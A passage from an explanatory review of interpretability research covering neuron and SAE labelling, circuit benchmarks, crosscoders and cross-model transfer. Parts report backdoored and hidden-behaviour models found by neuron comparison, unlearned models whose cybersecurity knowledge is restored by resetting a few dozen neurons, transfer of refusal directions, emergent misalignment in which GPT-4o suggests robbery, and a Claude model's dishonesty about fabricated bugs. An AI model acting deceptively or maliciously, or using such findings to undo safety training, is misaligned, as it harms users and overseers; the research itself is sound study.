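Simulation is the most demanding of these tests, because a description has to predict how strongly the neuron activates as well as the topic, and the score depends on how the model uses the neuron. Detection against random text is much easier. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in a thousand, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of both active and inactive passages. In 100,000 passages, the judge will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages will strongly activate the neuron. Passages on closely related topics would be harder to tell apart. Synthesis shows that a description captures something that drives the neuron very strongly, but the description could miss a rare second mode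 without lowering the score.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Most earlier audits described neurons by the texts that activate them. Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, instead looked at what the neurons contribute. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, so they could use the J-lens to list the words that vector promotes.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both when a prompt asks about a certain password-cracking tool and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". Its activation is negative in both cases, so it does this by subtracting its output vector. However, an automated description of the texts that activate the neuron did not mention John.

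Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This measure differs from Cammarata's 90% and is more lenient in one respect, because a neuron that responds to many unrelated topics passes if its contribution makes sense in each. The J-lens could also miss a second concept that has no short name.

They also tested the other two reasons for avoiding neurons. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, so researchers can compare neurons from different layers. Facts did turn out to be distributed, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. Researchers can therefore read how a model recalls a fact, but removing one neuron usually won't delete it.

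### Detecting, steering and auditing

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for a concept based on each neuron's top-activating passages, automated description and J-lens readout. The method needs no labelled examples.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search. Like SAE latents, they usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they are most useful for detection when no labels exist yet. They did better at steering, where adding their output vectors changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

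Neurons are convenient for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because each neuron in the new version has a counterpart in the old one. An SAE trained on the original model may not fit the new version, and a newly trained SAE would have different latents. Shone and Dunlap studied models that researchers had given hidden behaviours, comparing their neurons with those of the original models. Some had backdoors, which make a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger. Others had learned broad misbehaviour from narrow training data, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. The fine-tuned models reused functions that their neurons already had from pretraining, and comparing the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. In these cases, the researchers knew there was something to find and had the original model for comparison.

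### Hidden knowledge after unlearning

The clearest practical result is about unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge while keeping its other abilities. Shone and Dunlap studied 23 public models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity. Many of the models seemed to have forgotten the material when tested on a standard set of 1,987 four-option multiple-choice questions, and some scored close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

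In the standard test, a model answers with a letter from A to D. The researchers instead compared the probabilities a model assigned to the text of each answer. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions the original model had got right.

Unlearning hid the models' answers in two main ways. The methods with the best scores on the standard test worked much like a backdoor. After unlearning, certain neurons were 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but stayed weakly active on other text. The output of these neurons added noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer. Other methods apparently left the middle layers still able to compute the answer, but suppressed it near the end of the network. One of these was gradient ascent, which trains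 a model to make the unwanted text less likely. These methods also did more damage to unrelated text.

The interventions are stronger evidence than the answer rankings, since a correct answer might rank first simply because it sounds more plausible than the others. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that in some of the models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their pre-unlearning state brought back correct answers. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. For two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers also removed a single direction in activation space along which unlearning had shifted the activations. The share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first then rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

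The result also fits earlier evidence from models' behavior. In 2024, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about other forgotten facts that could not be inferred from the first ones. Accuracy on the other facts recovered to 88% of its original level. Neither finding shows how much a model could help someone carry out a real attack, which the 2026 study did not measure. Shone and Dunlap suspect that a method that truly removed the knowledge might score worse on current tests, because the knowledge is connected to other topics. They suggest separating dangerous information from the rest during the model's initial training.

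### Do readable neurons add up to a readable model?

Nanda also doubts that researchers could guarantee a complete picture, even if every neuron had a clear description. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. With 458,752 neurons, there are about 105 billion pairs to consider, before counting larger combinations.

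One reply is that a combination of neurons has no effect unless a later part of the model uses it. Cammarata makes this argument about a circuit that he and Chris Olah presented in 2020 as an example of superposition. In that circuit, an image model's car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons, but when Cammarata looked again, he found nothing that used the combination. If the part that uses a combination is an understandable neuron, its description will reveal the combination, so researchers don't need to check every pair. He also expects each explained neuron to make its neighbours easier to explain, although he calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

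This reply is weaker for language models, because their attention heads also read combinations of neuron outputs and have no neurons of their own to describe. The 2–4% of poles that nobody understands are also a problem. A model the size of Llama-3.1-8B would have roughly 18,000 to 37,000 of them, and a rare and dangerous behaviour could depend on just a few. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that explanations based on principal components, which combine many neurons, were both more complete and easier to interpret for the image model AlexNet. Under Cammarata's account, this result would be due to the architecture of AlexNet, which dates from 2012. However, the study measured completeness directly, unlike a count of understandable neurons.

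Goodfire, whose researchers produced both the 90% estimate and the 92.2% ablation, also has a commercial interest in these results. IBTimes UK reports that investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026. Results from Transluce, where Arora and colleagues did their work, and from Anthropic support the more modest claim that neurons are useful units of analysis, but they don't test whether 90% of neuron poles have a single function.

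### Looking for units in the weights

Neurons and SAE latents both divide up activations. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead. Researchers write a weight matrix as a sum of simple components and train the components to meet two conditions. They must add up to the original matrix, and on any one input, the model should need only a few of them, so that switching off the others leaves the output almost unchanged. A small example is

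[2 1; 1 2] = [1.5 1.5; 1.5 1.5] + [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5]

where a semicolon separates the rows. On the input (1, 1), the first component gives (3, 3) and the second gives (0, 0). On the input (1, −1), the first gives (0, 0) and the second gives (1, −1). Each input therefore needs only one component. Someone who read the matrix one row at a time, as one reads neurons, would find both rows active on both inputs and miss this division.

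A component can involve many neurons, and researchers can apply the same approach to the matrices in attention layers, which have no neurons. The approach also addresses Nanda's concern about combinations more directly, because a mechanism spread over several neurons can appear as one component. But learning the components takes extra compute, and researchers still have to work out what each one does. Whether components are easier to understand than neurons is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between mechanisms, since some may line up with neurons.

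## Labelling and testing structures by the million

Latents, neurons and weight components need descriptions before an investigator can use them, and a large model has too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers therefore have language models write the descriptions, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to SAE latents. EleutherAI, the research group where most of them work, released the pipeline openly.

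### From passages to a label

The pipeline has three steps.

1. Run the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each latent is active.
2. For each latent, show a second model 40 short passages that activate it, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description of the pattern.
3. Give the description to a judge, also a language model, and test how well it predicts the latent's activity on other passages.

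The first step misses some latents. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens. The passages in the second step are only 32 tokens long, so a latent that tracks something over several pages will probably get a poor label.

The third step can use several scores. Two of them, *simulation* and *detection*, are versions of the tests that Tigges and colleagues used on neurons. Simulation, the original method, is scored here by the correlation between predicted and true activation strengths. In detection, the judge decides only whether a passage activates the latent at all. In *fuzzing*, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens are the active ones.

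Suppose a latent has the label "suspension bridges", and the judge receives 100 passages that activate it and 100 that do not:

| | Judge predicts active | Judge predicts inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 60 hits | 40 misses |
| Latent inactive | 5 false alarms | 95 correct rejections |

The detection score is the share of correct answers, (60 + 95)/200 = 0.775, where guessing would give 0.5. The many misses suggest that the label is too narrow. A label that is too broad, such as "large structures", might give 95 hits and 40 false alarms, also scoring 0.775, so the score alone doesn't show how to improve a label.

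For the Gemma dictionary, the median label scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. When Paulo and colleagues gave latents random labels, the median was 0.51 on both.

### What the scores agree on and cost

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 labels and compared the ratings with the automatic scores. The table gives the rank correlations and the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. Embedding scoring measures how similar a label is to each passage, using a small model that turns texts into vectors.

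| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | $676 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | $3,600 or $18,700 |
| Detection | 0.59 | $588 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | about $50 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs information about the judge's probabilities that commercial providers don't offer for their best models. At these prices, scoring 10 million latents would cost about $59,000 with detection and about $1.9 million with the more expensive form of simulation.

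Writing the labels costs much less than checking them, although Paulo and colleagues' estimate of $200 per million latents looks too low. The 40 passages for each latent contain 1,280 tokens, and at the price per token implied by the detection costs, reading them for a million latents would cost more than $400.

The scores for one label can differ sharply. Fuzzing and simulation have a rank correlation of 0.75, but detection and simulation only 0.44. The label "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge could easily tell a marked link from other marked text, but it couldn't predict which parts of a link would activate the latent. Another label, for verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, because it described the right kind of word but not the contexts in which the latent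 activates. Using two scores with different weaknesses exposes such labels and takes little extra compute.

### Why the strongest activations can mislead

The simplest way to choose passages for the second step is to take those with the strongest activations. For one latent, this produced a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74 on detection. When Paulo and colleagues instead sampled passages from the latent's whole range, the new label also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character, and scored 0.93. The latent apparently responds to a string of letters as well as an idea. Someone who read only the top passages would have missed this, and testing the first label on those same passages would have made it look correct.

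Sampling from the whole range of activations can also fail. For a latent about food and leftovers, sampling this way produced a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while the label from the strongest activations scored 0.89. Since neither method is always better, a pipeline could generate both labels and keep the one that scores higher on the full range.

This choice may also explain part of the disagreement about neurons. Paulo and colleagues found SAE latents much easier to label than neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token. They weighted every tenth of the activation range equally in their tests, whereas Tigges and colleagues tested neuron descriptions mainly where neurons were strongly active. A neuron with a clear meaning at the top of its range and weak, mixed activity below it would do badly on Paulo and colleagues' tests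 but well on Tigges and colleagues'.

A label can also miss a unit's purpose because it describes only the inputs. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. *Intervention scoring* tests labels for such effects. The researchers have the model write text with and without an intervention on the latent, and calculate

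score = average of [log p(label | text with the intervention) − log p(label | text without it)]

If the judge gives the label "reputation" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after reading normal text and 1 in 50 after reading the altered text, the score is ln 20 ≈ 3. Comparisons are only fair between interventions that change the model's output probabilities by the same amount, because an intervention strong enough to force one word is trivial to label. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some latents that look meaningless may just need labels that describe their effects.

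Free-text labels are also hard to compare, because a model may describe similar latents in different words. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a structured language. The structured labels were as accurate as free-text ones but shorter and more consistent, and the researchers could use their structure to measure how complex the latents are in each layer.

### Agents that run their own experiments

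A model that labels a latent in one pass cannot check its guess. A research agent, a language model that can also run experiments, could write a sentence about Buffy and see whether the "buffer" latent responds. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system in which one agent proposes competing explanations and tests them on prompts designed to distinguish them. On Gemma 2 models, the system's explanations were better than one-pass labels. The system also keeps a record of its tests that a person can inspect.

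Results on circuits are less encouraging. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits that researchers had already described. For each attention head or MLP, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to test them, such as patching or inspecting attention. It repeated these steps until it chose to stop, after 14 tool calls on average. A baseline model received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass. Both often came close to the published descriptions, and the agent was not consistently better than the baseline.

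Haklay and colleagues then found reasons to distrust the comparison. One of the six tasks is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When they asked Claude about the GPT-2 circuit for this task without giving it any data, it listed the heads and their functions from memory. It had not mentioned this knowledge during the experiments. For another task, it could guess an explanation close to the published one.

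To see how much memory contributed, the researchers scrambled the experimental results by increasing amounts. Accuracy on IOI hardly changed until the data were about 70% noise, then fell steeply. The fall shows that Claude did use the data, but the steady accuracy before it could mean either that Claude relied on memory or that it could still interpret the data despite the noise.

The published answers can also be wrong, so an agent can lose marks for correctly rejecting a label. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

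Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They measured this change for every pair of heads, then scored each grouping from −1 to 1 on whether heads were more interchangeable within their own group than with heads in other groups. For IOI in GPT-2, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, the one-pass model's averaged −0.08 and random groups averaged −0.28. The test can show that a grouping is sensible, but not that the groups are described correctly.

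Another solution is to test agents on models whose circuits are known by design. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces such a benchmark, built on InterpBench, a collection of small models trained to contain particular circuits. But these models are much simpler than real ones, so a good score would not show that an agent can explain a circuit that formed on its own.

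### What a proposed structure has to pass

Even a label that predicts a unit's activity perfectly doesn't show what the unit does in the model. To show that a group of components performs a task, researchers intervene on them. Ablation can put the model in a state that it never reaches on real text. Patching avoids some of this by replacing a component's value with one from a *counterfactual* prompt, such as one that reverses the roles of Mary and John. If the counterfactual prompt instead contains a random new name, the circuit only has to account for why the model predicts Mary rather than that name, not why it predicts Mary rather than John.

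Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, turn these interventions into a standard test. They patch everything outside the circuit with counterfactual values and calculate

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the counterfactual answer, and "empty" means the model with every component patched. Suppose m is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty one, and 3 for the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is then 7/8.

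A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose two heads both copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but removing that circuit changes nothing, because the other head still does the job. Testing for completeness therefore means removing the circuit and checking that the behaviour disappears, as Arora and colleagues did with neurons. (The completeness score of an attribution graph measures something else.)

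Faithfulness can also exceed 1. If the circuit leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely, m might rise to 6 and faithfulness to 1.25. Whether this is good depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues use two scores. Both are based on a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, starting at 0.1% of the model's connections. CPR is the area under the curve, so it rewards circuits that outperform the model. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises any departure from the model's behaviour, and 0 is best. CMD is the better score for explaining an undesirable behaviour in full.

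To guard against circuits that pass by luck, Mueller and colleagues also score random circuits the same way and keep a private test set. For IOI, that set contains names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data.

### Results on the benchmark

The benchmark's circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. Its four models range from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. Most methods rank the connections between components by their estimated effect on the answer. *Attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once, and an integrated-gradients version averages several estimates to improve accuracy.

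*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reported a community competition on the benchmark, in which three teams submitted eight circuit methods. The table gives CMD scores for Llama-3.1-8B. The last row shows the only submission with results on several of the Llama tasks, a method that discards connections whose effect changes sign between samples of the data.

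| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Filtering unstable connections | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | not submitted |

Existing methods were already close to perfect on IOI and arithmetic, but further from it on the harder tasks. Arad and colleagues describe all the submissions as better than or comparable to the strongest baselines, but the score of 0.45 is far worse than that of plain attribution patching. The clearest gains were in CPR. On IOI in GPT-2, one team raised CPR from 2.30 to 2.43 by averaging the rankings of four methods. The team submitted results only for GPT-2 and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, so the gain may not carry over to larger models.

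Low CMD scores also leave some doubt about whether a method found the right connections. Mueller and colleagues checked this on a small model trained to contain a known circuit. The best method ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time. Patching each connection individually, which measures its effect exactly, scored only 28%, below the 44% for random rankings. The researchers had run it on fewer examples because it is so slow. It can also miss effects that appear only when several connections change together. As Arora and colleagues note, the benchmark's circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, so a good score doesn't show that a method can pick out the right neurons.

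The second track tests whether researchers can find a variable in the model that plays the same role as one in a proposed algorithm. One such algorithm is the addition taught in school, which carries a one when adding 17 + 25 to get 42 but carries nothing when adding 30 + 47. If a model stores the carry in some part of its activations, copying that part from its run on the second sum into its run on the first should make the model answer 32.

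The best baseline reached only 65% in Llama-3.1-8B, and results in Gemma 2 were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable or may store it non-linearly. The first explanation would fit Ameisen and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size of a sum on separate paths.

Other variables were easier to find. For the country of a city in Gemma 2, swapping along directions trained for this purpose gave the expected answer in 57% of cases, averaged over layers. Swapping selected coordinates of the activation gave 53%, and swapping selected SAE latents gave 49%, no better than swapping the whole activation. Mueller and colleagues summarise this as SAE features being no better than "neurons", by which they mean the coordinates of any hidden vector, including the residual stream, rather than the MLP neurons of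 the previous section. In the 2025 competition, one team improved on the baselines with low-dimensional and non-linear maps. A more flexible map can also fit a variable that the model doesn't use, so the tests on new inputs matter more.

### When the model does not fit on one processor

Exact tests are slow in large models. At 50 runs per second, ablating each of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons in turn takes two and a half hours for one prompt. Zhang and colleagues warn that beyond 100 billion parameters, detailed causal tests require too much compute to be practical, so researchers have to accept coarser units or use approximations.

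Memory is the other constraint. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB, while a common research processor has 48 GB. Engineers therefore split the model using *tensor parallelism*, which gives each processor a slice of every weight matrix. The processors compute parts of each layer and combine the results. Code that reads or changes activations has to work within this process without disrupting it.

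Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, built a system for this and tested it on models from 4 to 70 billion parameters, using four 48 GB processors. It records activations while the model generates text, so no second run is necessary. For the 70-billion-parameter model, saving one activation per layer for 1,500 tokens takes

1,500 tokens × 80 layers × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 2 GB

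and saving the attention output, MLP output and residual stream takes about 6 GB. The system applies the logit lens only after the text is finished, and keeps only the top few words. Saving a score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary would instead take about 31 GB for the residual stream alone. The same code can add a steering vector as the model runs.

Desai and colleagues' claim that existing techniques "fail to scale to contemporary 10B+ parameter models" is false for the field as a whole. Their evidence is one logit-lens tool that ran out of memory on larger models. Beaglehole and colleagues had already read activations from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 2025, and McKenzie and colleagues steered one. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, ran models of 70 and 72 billion parameters on two 48 GB processors by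 storing each weight in 4 bits.

The reported measurements also need checking. Desai and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 41 times over their version of the older tool, but the caption of their table of speeds contains a note to replace dummy values. Their steering results for Llama-3.1-8B include layers 35 and 62, although the model has only 32 layers. They also give two times, 61 and 75 seconds, for the same 1,500-token run. The storage calculation doesn't depend on these measurements, and the design is sensible, but the speeds need to be reproduced before they can be relied on.

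### Carrying results from one model to another

Finding and labelling structures would take far less work if researchers could reuse the results in the next model. Armstrong and colleagues tested such reuse for directions in 11 open models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair of models, they ran both on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They then used the map to transfer a direction to the second model and compared its effect there with that of the second model's own direction. For example, if the second model's own refusal direction raises its refusal rate on harmless requests from zero to 80%, and the transferred direction raises it to 43%, the transfer recovers 54% of the effect.

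That was the average for refusal when they fitted the map on ordinary questions. Adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised it to 102%. Random directions recovered at most 1%. Model size hardly mattered, and a direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model worked fully in a 70-billion-parameter one.

The extra prompts help because a map can only capture variation that is present in its training data. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the second changes only when a request is harmful. It stays constant on ordinary questions, so a map fitted to them gives it a weight of zero and sends a refusal direction of (0, 1) to zero. A map that Armstrong and colleagues fitted only on school maths problems recovered 2% of the refusal effect. This may explain some earlier failures. They cite work by Syed in which directions mapped between model families changed behaviour about as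 much as random directions did.

Transferring the refusal direction saves no labour, because anyone with 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts can compute it from scratch in the second model, and doing so recovered 97%. The result is more interesting as evidence that different models represent refusal in corresponding ways. Transfer saves more work for a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers, since finding it in a new model takes labelled questions. On ARC, the transferred direction recovered 88% of the gain in accuracy, about as much as a direction built from 25 labelled questions.

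There is less evidence about labels. EleutherAI's summary of *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that independently trained SAEs on nearby layers of the residual stream have very similar sets of labels. But this compares layers, and similar sets of labels don't guarantee that individual latents match. Armstrong and colleagues did not test SAE latents or circuits, so researchers still have to find and label these again for a new model.

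## How structures form in training, and models trained to be readable

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Researchers can run the same prompts through a series of checkpoints to see when a structure appears and when it starts to affect the output. Few developers publish their checkpoints, so most of this work uses a handful of open models, such as Pythia and the LLM360 project's Crystal and Amber.

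### When a concept becomes steerable

In *Linear Steerability in Language Models*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked when concepts became steerable in CrystalCoder, a model with 7 billion parameters. The concepts were six emotions and correctness on four sets of reading and science questions. Base models rarely give meaningful replies (one answered "You are stupid, I do not like you anymore" by announcing a band's new album), so they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogue before testing it.

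At each checkpoint, the researchers computed a new vector for each concept by applying PCA to the differences between activations for contrasting prompts. They then measured the vector's ID score, which is its dot product with the activation for a new prompt, and its steering effect. To measure the steering effect, they added the vector to the top ten layers and had ChatGPT rate the emotion in the reply, on a scale where the finished chat model's steered reply counts as 10.

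Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust took longer, and steering towards them gave unclear results even at the end. The model could express anger in response to a prompt before steering could produce it. ID scores for anger looked like noise before 48% of training and exceeded 0.8 in the higher layers after 68%.

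For the question sets, steering towards correct answers lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it only at later ones. The table compares the checkpoint where steering began to raise accuracy with the one that had the largest jump in ID score from one layer to the next.

| Question set | Steering starts to help | Largest jump in ID score |
|---|---|---|
| OBQA | 65% of training | 63% |
| RACE | 90% | 93% |
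| ARC, easier questions | 98% | 100% |
| ARC, harder questions | 99% | 99% |

She and her colleagues suggest that ID scores can be an early signal of steerability that takes little compute. But on two of the four question sets, the largest jump in ID scores came after steering had started to help, and nobody can identify the largest jump until training ends.

The timing may also depend as much on the method as on the model. Better extraction roughly doubled the number of steerable concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, so CrystalCoder may have represented sadness well before this method found a useful vector for it. The steering strength is another problem, because the paper gives 40 for all experiments but elsewhere puts the most effective strength at about 10 for Crystal models and 3 for Amber.

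### One dictionary for several models

To find structures that nobody has named, researchers could train an SAE on each checkpoint. But SAE latents vary from run to run, so one that appears only at the later checkpoint may not be new. A *crosscoder* avoids this by learning one dictionary for several models at once. For each token, it reads the activations of all the models and computes a single code z. Each latent has a separate direction for each model. With two models, a base model and its chat version, the reconstructions are

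x̂_base = z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + … + z_M b_M

x̂_chat = z₁c₁ + z₂c₂ + … + z_M c_M

leaving out the constants. If a latent is useful for only one model, its direction for the other should shrink to zero.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied this to checkpoints of Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training, and compared how much each latent affected the output at each checkpoint. A latent for the word fragment "ans", as in "vans", had 53% of its total effect at the first checkpoint, 33% at the second and 15% at the third, so the model relied on it less as training went on. When the checkpoints were far apart in training, reconstruction was slightly worse and more latents were dead.

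### Latents that only look new

Crosscoders can also show what chat training adds to a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer. They scored each latent by the lengths of its two directions:

score = ½ (1 + (‖c‖ − ‖b‖) / max(‖c‖, ‖b‖))

The score is 0.5 if the lengths are equal and 1 if the base direction is zero. A crosscoder with the usual L1 penalty produced 3,176 latents that scored above 0.9 and therefore appeared to exist only in the chat model. Most of them represented something also present in the base model.

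The penalty causes this error in two ways. First, it adds λz(‖b‖ + ‖c‖) to the loss for each latent, which can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a latent has strength 1 whenever it is active, and its concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.1 to the base model's. With λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest when the two directions have lengths 0.8 and 0. The latent then scores 1, even though the base model has the concept too.

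The other error, called latent decoupling, can occur even when the concept is equally strong in both models. If its length is 1 in each, one shared latent adds 2λ to the penalty. Two separate latents, one for each model, add λ each, so the penalty does not favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect these errors, they took a latent's chat direction and calculated the multiple of it, β, that best fits the base model's activations. They did the same for the chat model and compared the two:

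ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Computing the ratio on the crosscoder's reconstruction errors detects erased directions, and computing it on the reconstructions detects decoupling.

Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which largely prevents both errors. BatchTopK has no penalty that shrinks weak directions, and it limits how many latents can be active, which discourages using two latents where one would do. Most of this crosscoder's apparently chat-only latents passed both tests.

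To test whether these latents matter, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how much this narrowed the gap between the resulting word probabilities and the chat model's normal ones. Near the start of a reply, the higher-scoring half of the selected latents closed 50% of the gap, and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the scores did not identify the important latents.

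All the BatchTopK latents together closed 78% of the gap near the start of a reply but only 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the crosscoder's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than its latents did, so the latents miss much of what chat training changed.

Many of the chat-only latents are easy to interpret. Some respond to particular reasons for refusing a request, and one responds when the user states something false. Another reached an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Using the chat model's activations at these markers alone, and the base model's everywhere else, worked at least as well as adding the most chat-specific latents.

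A crosscoder cannot show whether chat training created a concept or only made an existing one active in new contexts. Minder and colleagues also mainly studied small models and middle layers.

### Reacting before the user has finished

The J-lens is another way to compare a base model with its chat version, because it describes both in the same vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes this comparison for one of Anthropic's Claude models. In one example, a user says they took Tylenol and the pain is gone. At the word "is", the chat model's J-lens showed "safe" if the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" if it was 8,000 mg. The base model's J-lens showed words such as "pain" and "now" for both doses.

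The researchers also wrote nine prompts in which a user mentions a bereavement while asking for practical help. Both models wrote sympathetic replies, and words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked highly in both J-lenses during the reply. In the chat model, these words also tended to rank highly while it was still processing the user's message. One explanation is that a chat model, unlike a base model, no longer has to predict the user's next word and can use those positions to prepare its reply. Nine prompts are too few to show how general this is.

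Post-training also added signs that the model monitors its own behaviour. When Claude played another character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often appeared in the J-lens just before it replied. When the researchers wrote the start of an answer that went against the model's stated preference, "BUT" appeared. In 88% of cases the model still argued for the answer, so its text alone would not have revealed the conflict.

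In one experiment, both models were told not to think about a concept while copying a sentence. The forbidden concept usually appeared in the J-lens of both models. "Damn" also appeared in 82% of trials in the chat model, compared with 30% in the base model. The word never appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. It might be a reaction to failing, but the researchers did not show that the failure caused it, and the instruction to suppress a thought could produce such words by itself.

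They also tried to change the J-space through training. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. Its average dishonesty score in tests about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect during the tests. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in its J-lens. Removing 176 related J-lens vectors raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's score unchanged, which suggests that the training worked largely through these vectors. In a second test, about deceptive instructions, removing such vectors reversed only part of the improvement.

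### How narrow training spreads bad behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

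To find the cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining. Their search had four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts, and rank the latents by how much their average activation increased.
2. Steer the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents.
3. Adjust the strength for each latent so that at most 10% of answers become incoherent, and keep the ten latents that cause the most misalignment.
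4. Read the texts that activate these ten most strongly.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Several others represent sarcasm or satire, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Adding these latents to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting them from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned.

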